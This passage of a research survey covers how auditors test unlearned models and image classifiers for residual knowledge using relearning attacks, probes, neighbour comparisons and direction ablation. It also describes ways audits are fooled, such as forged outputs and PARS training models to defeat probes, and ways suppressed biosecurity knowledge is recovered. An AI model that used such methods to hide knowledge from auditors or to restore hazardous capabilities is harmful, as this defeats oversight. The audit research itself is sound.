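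Relearning can find knowledge that is not detectable in the model's current hidden states. The input-set test can't, but it leaves the model unchanged and can show which inputs the model still connects, and where. Relearning results depend on the training data, number of steps and learning rate, and input-set results depend on the prompts, site and tolerance. Relearning can give a false positive when T reveals answers in V, and the input-set test can give one when a name hints at a birthplace. The best control for both tests is a model that never had the knowledge.

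The two results can combine in four ways:

| Input sets | Relearning | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the attribute | Restores the facts | Suppression after the site, as with the hidden birthdays |
| Reveal the attribute | Restores nothing | The knowledge remains, but this attack doesn't unlock it |
| Reveal nothing | Restores the facts | The weights hold knowledge that the states don't show |
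| Reveal nothing | Restores nothing | Removal, or a disguise that defeats both tests |

If one test detects knowledge and another doesn't, the positive result should take precedence, provided the control doesn't give the same result. RMU probably belongs in the third row, because the logit lens detected almost no knowledge in the unlearned model's hidden states, yet brief training restored most of the knowledge.

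The minor-component method might fall in the second row even if it removed the facts. It concentrates its changes where hidden states vary least, so those changes may hardly affect the distances between prompts. Sets that grouped people by town before unlearning could therefore change little afterwards. An auditor would have to check whether the model still uses the grouping to answer.

The fourth row is the result a developer wants, but it isn't proof of unlearning, because the Boolean network with the lowered bias would also fall in that row even though its weights still encode the clause.

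An auditor could also combine the two tests, though nobody appears to have tried this. In the example of the eight authors, the auditor would train the unlearned model on the birthplaces of Abel, Dunne, Brandt and Corso, then build input sets for the other four. If Egan and Holt now fall into one set and Frost and Grady into another, the weights may still hold their birthplaces, even if the model doesn't name the cities. A random division of four authors into two pairs would match the cities one time in three, so a real test would need many more authors. It would also need to repeat the same training on a retrained reference model for comparison.

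## Probing audits: what a trained reader recovers from hidden states

A probing audit tests for forgotten knowledge by training a probe to read it from the model's hidden states. Unlike a relearning attack, it doesn't change the model's weights. If the probe succeeds, either the hidden states held the knowledge in a usable form or the probe learned it during its own training.

### How probes read a hidden state

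The most common design is the linear probe. For each possible answer k it has a list of weights wₖ and a number bₖ, and for a hidden state h it picks the answer with the highest score

wₖ · h + bₖ.

The auditor trains the weights on inputs with known answers and tests the probe on other inputs.

A nearest-centre probe picks the answer whose centre μₖ is closest to the hidden state h. The auditor computes each centre by averaging the hidden states for that answer, so the probe has no weights to train. This design is the most similar to the input-set test because both rely on distance.

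A generative probe replaces the model's last linear map with one that reads an earlier layer, so it can produce an answer token by token instead of choosing from a fixed list.

### Image classifiers with a forgotten class

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used linear and nearest-centre probes to check image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. They tested seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. The probes read the last hidden layer, and they trained the linear probe on every class, including the forgotten one.

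The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten class for CIFAR-10 networks that had to forget one class. It omits the seventh method, which was further training on the other classes. Networks trained this way still recognised the forgotten class about half the time.

| Network | How it forgets | Own output | Linear probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
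| Retrained | Never sees the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| SalUn | Trains on wrong labels, changing only the most relevant weights | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| Random-label | Trains on wrong labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| UNSIR | Trains on disruptive noise, then repairs the other classes | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to disagree with the original on the class | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| NegGrad+ | Gradient ascent on the class, descent on the rest | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
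| SVD | Calculates which directions are specific to the class and suppresses them | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 |

Judged by the models' outputs, all six methods unlearned the class almost perfectly, but a linear probe on the hidden states still recognised it most of the time for every method. Gao and colleagues call this an illusion of unlearning. The evidence for an illusion is good for SalUn and Random-label, because the probe did much better on them than on the retrained network.

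A network that had never seen the class but had learned from similar ones scored 77.4 per cent, so SCRUB's 74.8 per cent is not in itself evidence of incomplete forgetting. SCRUB scored higher than the retrained network on the nearest-centre probe, but its result varied by about 11 points depending on the forgotten class, so these figures don't establish whether SCRUB left any information about the class behind.

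A different measure does separate SCRUB from retraining. *Erased, but Not Gone* measured how closely the arrangement of a network's hidden states matched that in ten retrained CIFAR-10 networks, using an index on which 1 is a perfect match. On the forgotten class, SCRUB scored 0.517, while another retrained network scored 0.800. This shows that SCRUB's hidden states differ from a retrained network's, but not that the difference is knowledge about the class.

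The comparison with retraining also varies across datasets. On CIFAR-100 with one forgotten class, the linear probe reached 85.2 per cent accuracy on the retrained network and only 75.0 per cent on the original. Compared with retraining, no method appeared to have retained information about the forgotten class. The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Tiny-ImageNet with 20 forgotten classes, where the probe reached 30.4 per cent on the retrained network but between 54.7 and 61.1 per cent on networks from the five methods that had cut output accuracy below 10 per cent.

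### Changing only the last layer

Gao and colleagues explain the illusion by a regularity called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's hidden states for each class bunch tightly around their centre μₖ, and the last layer's weights wₖ for that class point in the same direction as the centre. After unlearning, the weights still matched the centres for the retained classes but not for the forgotten one. If the hidden states stay fixed, they prove, gradient ascent on class k leads to

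wₖ = −(1 − γ)μₖ, with γ between 0 and 1.

The weights for the class then point exactly away from its own images, which remain as tightly bunched as before.

To test this, they let the methods change only the last layer, which left every hidden state identical to the original network's. On CIFAR-10, Random-label still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept it at 93.4 per cent on the others, slightly higher than when it could change the whole network.

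Their remedy ties each class's last-layer weights to its current centre during unlearning, so that training can lower the output only by moving the hidden states. With UNSIR, this cut the linear probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 85.3 to 31.2 per cent, far below the retrained network's 77.4, so the method erased more than retraining would. With Random-label and SalUn, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above the retrained network's, at about 85 per cent each, although the paper describes the remedy as consistently beating the retrained network on the probe. With Random-label, the network itself also still recognised the class 80.7 per cent of the time.

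In *One-Point Contraction*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) recovered a forgotten class without training on the forgotten images. They used only images from outside the forget set to fit a linear map from the unlearned network's last hidden layer to the original network's. Across 14 unlearning methods, this restored accuracy on the forgotten images to within 5 to 15 per cent of the original's. The map cannot have learned those images, but the original network's representation supplies some knowledge of them. Running the same procedure on a network retrained without the forget set is therefore a necessary control.

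Their own method pulls the hidden states of all forgotten images towards zero, and it was the only one in their comparison to withstand this recovery. Pulling states towards zero shrinks their lengths as well as the differences between them, so relative distances need not fall, and the sets in the input-set test might still sort the images by class.

### Why a decoder can miss what a hidden state carries

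A language model also ends in a linear map, which Reisizadeh and colleagues call its decoder. They prove a theorem about how much the hidden state and the output can differ in what they reveal. The proof starts from the fact that adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the output.

Let W be the decoder's matrix and v a direction of length 1. Moving the hidden state one unit along v changes the scores by Wv. The decoder's sensitivity to v is the largest change that remains after subtracting the best constant λ:

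Δ = min over λ of maxᵢ |(Wv)ᵢ − λ|

Let S be the secret, such as the answer to a question about a fictitious author. The theorem splits the hidden state R into

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ.

Here r₀ is the average state and μ_S is the average position along v for inputs with secret S. The number ζ is random variation along v, with variance τ², and ξ is everything at right angles to v. If C is the text so far and Z is the next token, then

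I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ Δ² · Var(μ_S).

N(μ_S) is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. The first bound is the minimum that the hidden state reveals about the secret. It is high when different secrets move the state to positions along v that are far apart relative to the random variation, and it does not depend on the decoder. The second bound is the maximum that the output can reveal, and it falls to zero as the decoder becomes insensitive to v.

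Suppose μ_S is normally distributed with variance 15 and τ² is 1. The hidden state then carries at least ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits about the secret. If Δ is 0.01, the output reveals at most 0.0001 × 15 = 0.0015 nats, or about 0.002 bits.

The theorem applies less widely than this suggests. For a secret with only a few possible values, such as Quito or Tallinn, the entropy power is zero, so the first bound gives no guarantee, although the hidden state may still reveal the city. The proof also assumes that ζ and ξ vary independently of the prompt, whereas in an ordinary language model the prompt determines the hidden state. The result therefore shows that a decoder in an idealised model can hide a secret this way, but only experiments can show whether unlearning methods do.

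### Generative probes on three benchmarks

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for every layer of each unlearned model, starting from the model's own decoder. They trained each one on 80 per cent of the questions in the forget set and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

| Benchmark | Model | Forgotten material | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors | Whether the answer implies the true one |
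| MUSE | Llama 2, 7 billion | 100 news articles and 100 questions | Overlap with the true wording |
| WMDP | Zephyr-7B | Biosecurity questions without answer options | A language model's grade from 1 to 4 |

On TOFU, almost every method leaked more from its hidden states than from its output. On MUSE, the models reproduced almost none of the news articles' wording, but the probes recovered a good deal of it at several layers. On WMDP, three methods scored close to zero at the output while the probes still recovered substantial hazardous content.

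Generative probes recovered considerably more information from RMU's hidden states than from NPO's. This was the most surprising result, because RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP (31.2 per cent, against 42.5 for NPO) and linear probes had found almost nothing in its hidden states in its first evaluation.

The generative probe is also a linear map from hidden state to token scores, so non-linearity does not explain its better results. The difference may be that the earlier probes had to identify the right option from a single hidden state, whereas a generative probe reads a new state for each token of its answer, after the model's layers have processed the answer so far. A trained decoder can also learn to ignore the large vector that RMU adds to hazardous prompts, while the logit lens cannot.

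Two features of the design make the amount of leakage uncertain. TOFU has twenty questions per author, so a random split puts about sixteen of them in the probe's training data, and the probe may be able to infer the other four answers from those. Reisizadeh and colleagues also did not probe a reference model trained without the forget set. Training such a model on TOFU takes little compute, and Gao and colleagues' results show how much comparing against one can change the conclusion.

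### PARS: training a model to defeat probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues then built an unlearning method, PARS, around their probes. It trains probes at four layers and changes the model so that even the best of them fail. Training minimises

forget loss + α · retain loss − β · average probe loss,

where the probes are always the best ones for the current model. The minus sign rewards the model when the probes do badly. The forget loss is NPO's, and training takes two to three times as long as with NPO alone.

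Each unlearned model was trained for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set to test how well the forgetting lasts. The table shows scores before and after this training, and lower is better. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

| Method | TOFU answers | News wording | News facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 → 31.9 | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
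| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| RMU | 17.4 → 26.4 | – | – |
| SAM | – | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS resisted relearning best on the news articles, but on TOFU it only tied with NPO. According to the paper's introduction, PARS reduced the two news scores by 61 and 19 per cent compared with SAM, but the reductions in the table are 35 and 10 per cent. The introduction also describes forgetting on TOFU as "perfect", although the score is 13.0. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question, leakage was still 73.7 for PARS, compared with 84.3 for the original model.

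The attack itself taught the models some of the text. After the attack, SimNPO scored well above the original model on the wording of the news articles, and knowledge left over from before unlearning can't explain a score that high. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of each increase.

An auditor can't check PARS with the same kind of probe, because training aimed for a low score on it. RMU poses the same problem for the input-set test. A fair audit of PARS would need to probe other layers or use a different family of readers.

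### Does the probe read the answer or learn it?

The standard objection to probing is that a probe may be accurate without using the model's knowledge. Almost every prompt has its own hidden state, so a flexible enough probe can learn to recognise each name and match it to the right answer. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, and that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

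The simplest reply is to test the probe on facts independent of those it was trained on, as Deeb and Roger do with relearning. This doesn't work for forgotten image classes, because a probe can't recognise a class without training on examples of it.

Another reply comes from Hewitt and Liang, who introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random label, so that the probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it,

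selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on random labels could have memorised most of its answers. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments, linear probes had a larger gap between these two scores (higher selectivity) than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

Selectivity doesn't completely isolate the probe's contribution, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped sharply when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. A trained model evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which also helps the probe memorise random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly the labels can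 be encoded using the hidden states, which accounts for the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy.

The best control is again a model that never had the knowledge. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore subtracts the probe's accuracy on a retrained model from its accuracy on the unlearned one, and treats only a positive difference as a sign of remaining information. A network with random weights is a weaker control because it shows what the architecture and the input provide, but not what a model would have learned from the retained data.

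A reader that is also a language model may answer from its own training instead of from the hidden states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that on some tasks, such a reader did no better with the hidden states than with the input text alone. An auditor who uses one to test for knowledge of measles must first make sure that it can't answer the questions from its own training.

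### Trying probes on models with a known history

These controls are all meant to make a single result easier to interpret. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, instead asked whether probes give the right answer on models where that answer is already known. The set-up resembles the eight-author example. It uses 156 invented people, each with one of 12 birth cities, and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. The models learned the cities of 108 people and then had to forget 48 of them.

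Kaleem trained reference models that never learned those 48 cities. Kaleem also made models that had certainly kept the cities by running NPO with the lower layers frozen, which left the hidden states in those layers unchanged whatever happened to the output. Kaleem tested the linear probes only on people who were not in the probes' training data.

The table shows AUROC results for Qwen3. AUROC here is the chance that a forgotten person scores higher on the model being tested than on one that was never taught. A value of 0.5 means the measure doesn't distinguish between the two models.

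| Measure | Lower layers frozen | NPO on the whole model | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Recovery after relearning other people's cities | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |

When questioned, the frozen-layer models scored 0.52 to 0.55, so their answers revealed almost none of the knowledge that the probe found in their hidden states. The same probe gave the RMU model exactly the same score as the never-taught model, but training the RMU model on half of the forgotten people also restored its knowledge of the other half's cities. Probes and relearning disagreed in the same way about NPO on GPT-2 Small.

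The relearning result deserves more weight here, since nobody could infer one invented person's city from another's. But it rests on a comparison with only one never-taught model, and NPO on Qwen3 met Kaleem's limit on general damage only after Kaleem relaxed it. The result probably arose because the weights stayed close to those that had encoded the cities, even though a linear reader could no longer recover the cities from the hidden states.

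Another test needed only the model's output. All the unlearned models gave the true city a much lower probability than the never-taught models did. On GPT-2 Small, the average log-probability was −9 for a never-taught model and about −35 for a model unlearned with NPO. Part of this drop was general damage, because it also appeared for people no model had learned about. The rest was specific to the forgotten people, but it doesn't prove that the model still knows their cities, since unlearning might have lowered the probability of every city for those names.

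### When can an auditor recognise suppression?

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) defines knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring the answer back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. It classifies RMU and NPO as erasure, and for both methods its probe's score falls to the level of unknown facts. But Łucki and colleagues used only an adversarial prompt prefix to recover much of what RMU had hidden. A method's classification under this definition therefore depends on how hard people have tried to recover the answers.

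Auditors can also edit hidden states to look for knowledge that unlearning left behind. The study that fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics also tested whether they were merely refusing to answer. Refusal often depends on a single direction in the hidden states, and removing that direction makes a model comply. Only one version, a variant of RMU, had a direction clean enough to test properly. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 per cent to zero, but no biosecurity knowledge came back. The test was inconclusive for the other five versions, in several cases because the model produced incoherent text or no longer refused much.

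The same study then removed a direction along which the unlearned model's states differed from the original's on hazardous prompts. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions rose from 28.0 to 53.9 per cent for RMU and from 26.6 to 56.4 per cent for NPO, while general knowledge stayed flat. Removing random directions had no such effect, which is good evidence that the recovery was specific to the chosen direction. However, the NPO model's text was incoherent before and after the edit, so its higher score may not mean that it could use the knowledge. An auditor can recognise suppression only if the edit suits the way the unlearning method hides knowledge and the model still works well enough to show the result.

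### Probes and input sets compared

A probe tests whether one family of readers can recover one piece of information from the hidden states. A modified version of the eight-author example shows how much the choice of reader matters. In the original example, the state was (3, c, p), where c gave the city and p was a small individual variation. Suppose instead that the state is (3, a, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1. They have the same sign for authors from Quito and opposite signs for authors from Tallinn, and two authors have each of the four combinations.

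| Hidden states | Linear probe | Nearest-centre probe | Input sets, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = ±1 | Finds the city | Finds the city | 1 bit |
| c = ±0.05 | Finds the city | Finds it if p averages out | 0 bits |
| a and b combined | At most 6 of 8 right | Guesses | 1 bit |
| c = 0 | Guesses | Guesses | 0 bits |

When c is shrunk to ±0.05, the input sets give the same false pass, but a linear probe avoids this error by putting a large weight on c. When the city is encoded in the combination of a and b, no straight boundary separates the two cities, and both have the same centre. The input sets still sort the authors correctly, because each combination forms a set of two authors from the same city. A later feed-forward step could use this arrangement, so a linear probe's failure would be misleading. In the small networks studied by Samanta and colleagues, a linear probe also missed a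 feature that a probe built from decision trees detected.

The input-set test is a kind of reader that guesses an author's city from neighbouring inputs. It rules out every other reader at a site only when the hidden states there are identical, not merely close.

The auditor can also build input sets without first choosing a question. The sets from GPT-2 XL that grouped Philippine names came from prompts about other things, and a probe for birthplaces would not have found that connection. But the auditor needs a good sample of prompts, since a connection can't appear unless at least two prompts share it. A probe needs examples too, and they must be labelled, but it can learn which of thousands of directions matter, whereas distance counts them all equally.

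Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a test that also works without a trained reader and removes some of the irrelevant directions. They take the hidden state for a question about a concept and subtract the state for the same question with the names made anonymous:

Δvᵢ = h(question i) − h(anonymous version of question i)

Shared wording largely cancels out in the differences, which should point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models tested, differences for Harry Potter questions were more aligned than those for TOFU's fictitious authors. Knowledge may not fully explain this, because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU's concern separate people. After unlearning, prompts with examples meant to elicit the knowledge recovered less of it from models with more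 scattered differences (a rank correlation of −0.51), but the direction of the relationship depended on the type of attack.

An auditor could use the same subtraction before building input sets, so that two authors count as neighbours only if their names change the hidden state in similar ways. Kaleem's models would suit this test because they have four forgotten people for each of the 12 cities. The frozen-layer models should fail wherever the original model's sets sort people by city, because the states there are unchanged. RMU would probably get another false pass, since a linear probe found no trace of the cities.

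## Deletion of private records: comparing neighbours before and after

When a person asks a company to delete their records, an auditor has the records themselves and, if the company cooperates, the model before and after the deletion. The auditor rarely has a question to test, such as where Wattenbach was born. Several audits from 2026 use the records and both versions of the model to check whether the deletion changed which inputs lie close together inside the model. These audits are the most similar published methods to the input-set test. Most examine image and face classifiers, because researchers can feasibly retrain such networks many times.

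### Following a record's neighbours

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a company can forge a model's outputs to pass output-only checks while leaving the model's internal representation of the data unchanged. Their alternative, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), compares hidden states in the original and unlearned models. The auditor runs both models on the forgotten records, an equal number of retained records and up to 10,000 reference inputs. This requires access to the hidden states, but not to the weights or a retrained model.

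RUV gives every record four scores. One measures how much the set of active and strongest units has changed, and another is the cosine distance between the record's old and new hidden states. The other two concern neighbours. Let N_o(x) be the k reference inputs whose hidden states are closest to that of record x in the original model, and N_u(x) the k closest in the unlearned model. The score for neighbour persistence is

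1 − |N_o(x) ∩ N_u(x)| / |N_o(x) ∪ N_u(x)|,

which is 0 if x keeps all its neighbours and 1 if it loses them all. Zhou and colleagues set k to 10. Every input has ten nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so this score needs no tolerance ε, unlike a near-identical set.

The last score measures loss of support. The auditor finds the reference input with the same label that is most similar to x, and then computes r(x), the share of reference inputs that have no closer match of their own. The score is

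r_o(x) − r_u(x),

the drop in this share from the original model to the unlearned one. If a photo of a cat had a closer match than 80 per cent of the reference photos before unlearning and 30 per cent afterwards, it scores 0.5. A record can change all its neighbours without losing support, provided that the new ones are just as close.

Suppose that a developer deletes the record of Abel, one of the eight authors, and that k is 2. Abel's nearest neighbours change from Dunne and Egan to Egan and Holt. The two sets share one author and contain three in total, so the score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. If Grady, whose record stays, has the same two neighbours as before, Grady scores 0. The deletion has therefore affected Abel more than Grady. But Dunne, Egan and Holt all come from Quito, so someone could still infer Abel's birthplace from the neighbours as reliably as before.

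### From four scores to a verdict

Almost any further training moves hidden states, so RUV looks for changes that are larger for the forgotten records than for the retained ones. It standardises each score and computes the gap

G = average over forgotten records − average over retained records.

When the request covers individual images, the retained images come from the same classes as the forgotten ones.

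The auditor then needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance. RUV shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" among the records 1,000 times and recomputes all four gaps each time. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled gaps, each real gap becomes

Z = (G − μ) / σ.

The test statistic is the second largest of the four Z values. For SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forgotten data, the Z values averaged 0.96, 1.33, 1.75 and 1.98 on requests to delete individual images, so the second largest is 1.75. RUV accepts the deletion if the statistic exceeds the 951st smallest of the 1,000 shuffled statistics. At least two of the four Z values must therefore exceed this threshold, but which two can differ between unlearning methods.

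If the forgotten and retained records are interchangeable, a model that treats them alike passes the test at most about 5 per cent of the time. This assumption is reasonable for individual images with controls from the same class. It is less safe when the request covers a whole class, because any further training may affect images of cats differently from images of lorries. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that equal group sizes do not guarantee a fair comparison in that case.

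### What the accuracy figures count

Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, using residual networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers. A class request removed one class or one person, and a sample request removed 10 per cent of the training images, spread over the classes. They read the last hidden layer for class requests and all the earlier blocks for sample requests. They trained ten original models per setting, made ten requests to each and audited every result ten times.

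RUV averaged 98.9 per cent accuracy for class requests and 94.9 per cent for sample requests. In a separate experiment, neighbour persistence was the best single score, with 91.6 per cent for class requests and 84.8 per cent for sample requests.

These accuracy figures are averages over six methods: full retraining, a scheme that retrains only the affected parts of an ensemble, and four approximate methods, including SCRUB, SalUn and SSD. Zhou and colleagues counted a verdict as correct whenever RUV accepted a model on which one of these methods had run. The accuracy therefore measures how well RUV detects that someone ran an unlearning method on the requested data, not how often the data's influence was gone.

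RUV is good at this narrower task. It rejected more than 99 per cent of the submissions with forged outputs, 97.6 per cent of networks that had forgotten a different class from the one requested, and 96.8 per cent of networks that had only been trained further on the class they were supposed to forget. Without the retained controls, accuracy fell to 84.2 per cent for class requests and 77.4 per cent for sample requests.

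Partial deletion is harder to catch. When retraining excluded only a quarter of the images requested for deletion, RUV accepted the deletion at most 7 per cent of the time. When retraining excluded three quarters, RUV accepted 84 per cent of class deletions and 65 per cent of sample deletions, although a quarter of the requested images were still in the training data.

RUV also depends on large deletion requests. With 5,000 images in each group, a Z value of 2, typical for retraining on sample requests, corresponds to an average difference of at most about 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to detect in a single photo. If a person asks to delete one photo and the auditor compares it with one control, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so no result can be rare enough to pass. The smallest sample requests in the study covered 1 per cent of the data, or 500 images on CIFAR-10.

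### RULER, with and without a retrained model

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, propose measures that produce a value for every record. Their measure M₂ requires a retrained reference that started from the same random weights as the original model. Let sim(x) be the cosine similarity between the hidden state of x in the unlearned model and its hidden state in the retrained one. Then

M₂ = mean of sim(x) over forgotten records − median of sim(x) over retained records.

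A negative value means that the unlearned model matches the retrained one less well on forgotten records than on retained ones.

M₄ needs only the unlearned model. For every record, the auditor measures the similarity to its closest neighbour among the retained records, excluding itself. M₄ is the share of retained records whose closest neighbour is no closer than the forgotten record's, averaged over all forgotten records. If forgotten records blend in with the retained ones, M₄ should be about 0.50. Cosma and Finke interpret a higher value as a trace of memorisation and a lower one as a sign that unlearning has pushed the record too far from its neighbours.

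The researchers applied four unlearning methods to small networks trained on ten data tables, such as bank and medical records, and removed 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the rows. On average, all four methods passed the usual output tests, including membership inference. But M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly negative in 10 of them.

The gaps are tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047, and they depend heavily on the use of a median, because M₂ subtracts the retained records' median similarity from the forgotten records' mean. Suppose five retained records have similarities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90. Their median is 0.99 and their mean is 0.97, so five forgotten records with the same similarities would give M₂ = −0.02, although the two groups are identical. Cosma and Finke report that M₂ centres on zero when they compare pairs of independently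 retrained networks, which partly answers this concern. But when they used the mean for both groups, only 3 of the 12 results were significant and 5 changed sign. Ordinary training in small batches also reversed the sign for three of the four methods. M₂ is therefore weak evidence that these models kept anything from the forgotten records.

M₄ has a different problem, which is that a network can get a perfect score before it unlearns anything. On CIFAR-10, a residual network that had trained on the images and not yet unlearned any of them scored 0.501. Cosma and Finke take such a value to mean that unlearning may be unnecessary, but an auditor who was told that the network had already forgotten the images would see the same score. On the same type of network, the method NegGrad+ lowered M₄ to between 0.03 and 0.16 across three image collections, so unlearning made the forgotten images more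 conspicuous than before.

The most relevant case for privacy is a network that Cosma and Finke trained to classify gender in 4,324 photographs of 158 people. They then tested methods for making it forget all photos of certain people. Before unlearning, M₄ was 0.94, 0.77 and 0.73 for the three sizes of forget set. No method brought it back to 0.50. Gradient ascent and further training on the other photos left it between 0.70 and 0.91, and SCRUB overshot to 0.24 on the smallest set.

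Cosma and Finke conclude that the network had memorised identities, but the direction of the effect is puzzling. The forget set contained every photo of the chosen people, so the closest retained neighbour of a forgotten photo always shows somebody else, while the closest neighbour of a retained photo may show the same person. If the network grouped photos by person, the forgotten photos should have scored low, but they scored high. Also, 0.50 is the right target only if a network that never trained on these people would score 0.50 for them.

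### Altered copies of a forgotten image

An auditor can also look for neighbours of the input itself. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered forgotten images too slightly for people to notice. For more than 7 per cent of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, the unlearned network still correctly classified altered versions that a retrained network misclassified. An audit that uses only the original images would miss this.

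Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near a given image is "inevitable" in high dimensions, even if the unlearned and retrained models are almost indistinguishable in the sense of the formal definition with tolerances κ and δ. The guarantee is weaker than the word suggests. It assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and it holds with a probability of at most about

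2δ / (1 − e^−κ).

For κ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 0.00003. The experiment gives a stronger reason for concern, but an auditor would also need to know how often two retrained networks disagree in the same way.

### When the retrained model also recognises the data

A good reference model makes all of these comparisons easier to interpret, but choosing one is harder than it looks. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods for making vision transformers forget the class "bird". The transformers had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on CIFAR-10. One method was retraining, which here meant returning to the ImageNet-21K checkpoint and training on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes.

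To test for remaining knowledge, Jang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. They picked the features that best indicated birds and changed each one in the unlearned network to

h_unl + α(h_orig − h_unl),

where h_orig and h_unl are the feature's values in the original and the unlearned network. They then let the unlearned network finish its computation. Eight of the 12 methods recognised more than 80 per cent of the birds again after an edit at one or more of the three layers tested. Retraining was among them, with 95.7 to 99.6 per cent.

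Jang and colleagues conclude that retraining does not remove robust features that the network learned in pretraining. This is plausible, since ImageNet-21K contains many birds, but the test injects the original network's feature values and, with α = 10, greatly exaggerates them. A feature with the value 2 in the original network and 0.5 in the unlearned one becomes 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5. Some of the "restored" knowledge therefore comes from the original network, and the test establishes that the later layers can still use it. The result for EU-K, a method that resets some of the layers, is ambiguous for the same reason. It stayed at 0 per cent, perhaps because the bird features were gone or because the new layers could not use the injected ones.

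Networks can also gain such knowledge without pretraining. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, retrained networks from random weights without one class. They averaged the hidden states of five images from the missing class and checked whether other images of that class were closest to this average. On CIFAR-10, 41.5 per cent of the images were, compared with 25.5 per cent for an untrained network. A linear probe recognised 91.8 per cent. As with the other retrained classifiers, training on similar classes is enough to separate much of the missing one.

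The probe's result also depends heavily on how the auditor trains it. On CIFAR-10 networks retrained without a class, Habbati and colleagues got 91.8 per cent, Gao and colleagues 77.4, and *Erased, but Not Gone* 45.1. The forgotten classes and the networks' training also differed, and the reference networks in *Erased, but Not Gone* had started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. An auditor therefore has to run the same probe on a reference model with the same history as the audited one, rather than take a reference value from the literature.

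One reference model is not enough either. *Erased, but Not Gone* takes its normal range from the differences among its ten retrained networks, whose similarity to each other on the forgotten class was usually between 0.78 and 0.84. By design, a result outside this range shows that a model differs from retrained ones, but a result inside it doesn't prove that the model forgot anything.

The unlearned networks often differed more from the retrained ones on the retained images than on the forgotten ones. Most methods moved the average hidden state of the forgotten class in roughly the same direction as retraining did, but SCRUB and SSD moved the average for the retained images partly in the opposite direction. Some mismatches coincided with faster relearning. After training on five forgotten images, the SSD networks recognised 90 per cent of the class within 25 to 35 passes through the data,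 while the retrained networks that reached 90 per cent needed 44 to 48. SCRUB needed 4 or 5, but by then it no longer recognised any of the other classes, so its speed is weak evidence of what it had kept.

### New neighbours, same information

A model can differ from the original, resemble a retrained model and still hold the information, so each property needs separate evidence. The table combines two studies of the same type of network on CIFAR-10. The acceptance rates come from Zhou and colleagues, and the other columns from *Erased, but Not Gone*. The POUR-P method changes only the last hidden layer.

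| Network | Accepted by RUV | Similarity to retrained networks | Linear probe on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 99.6% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 99.2% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 98.4% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
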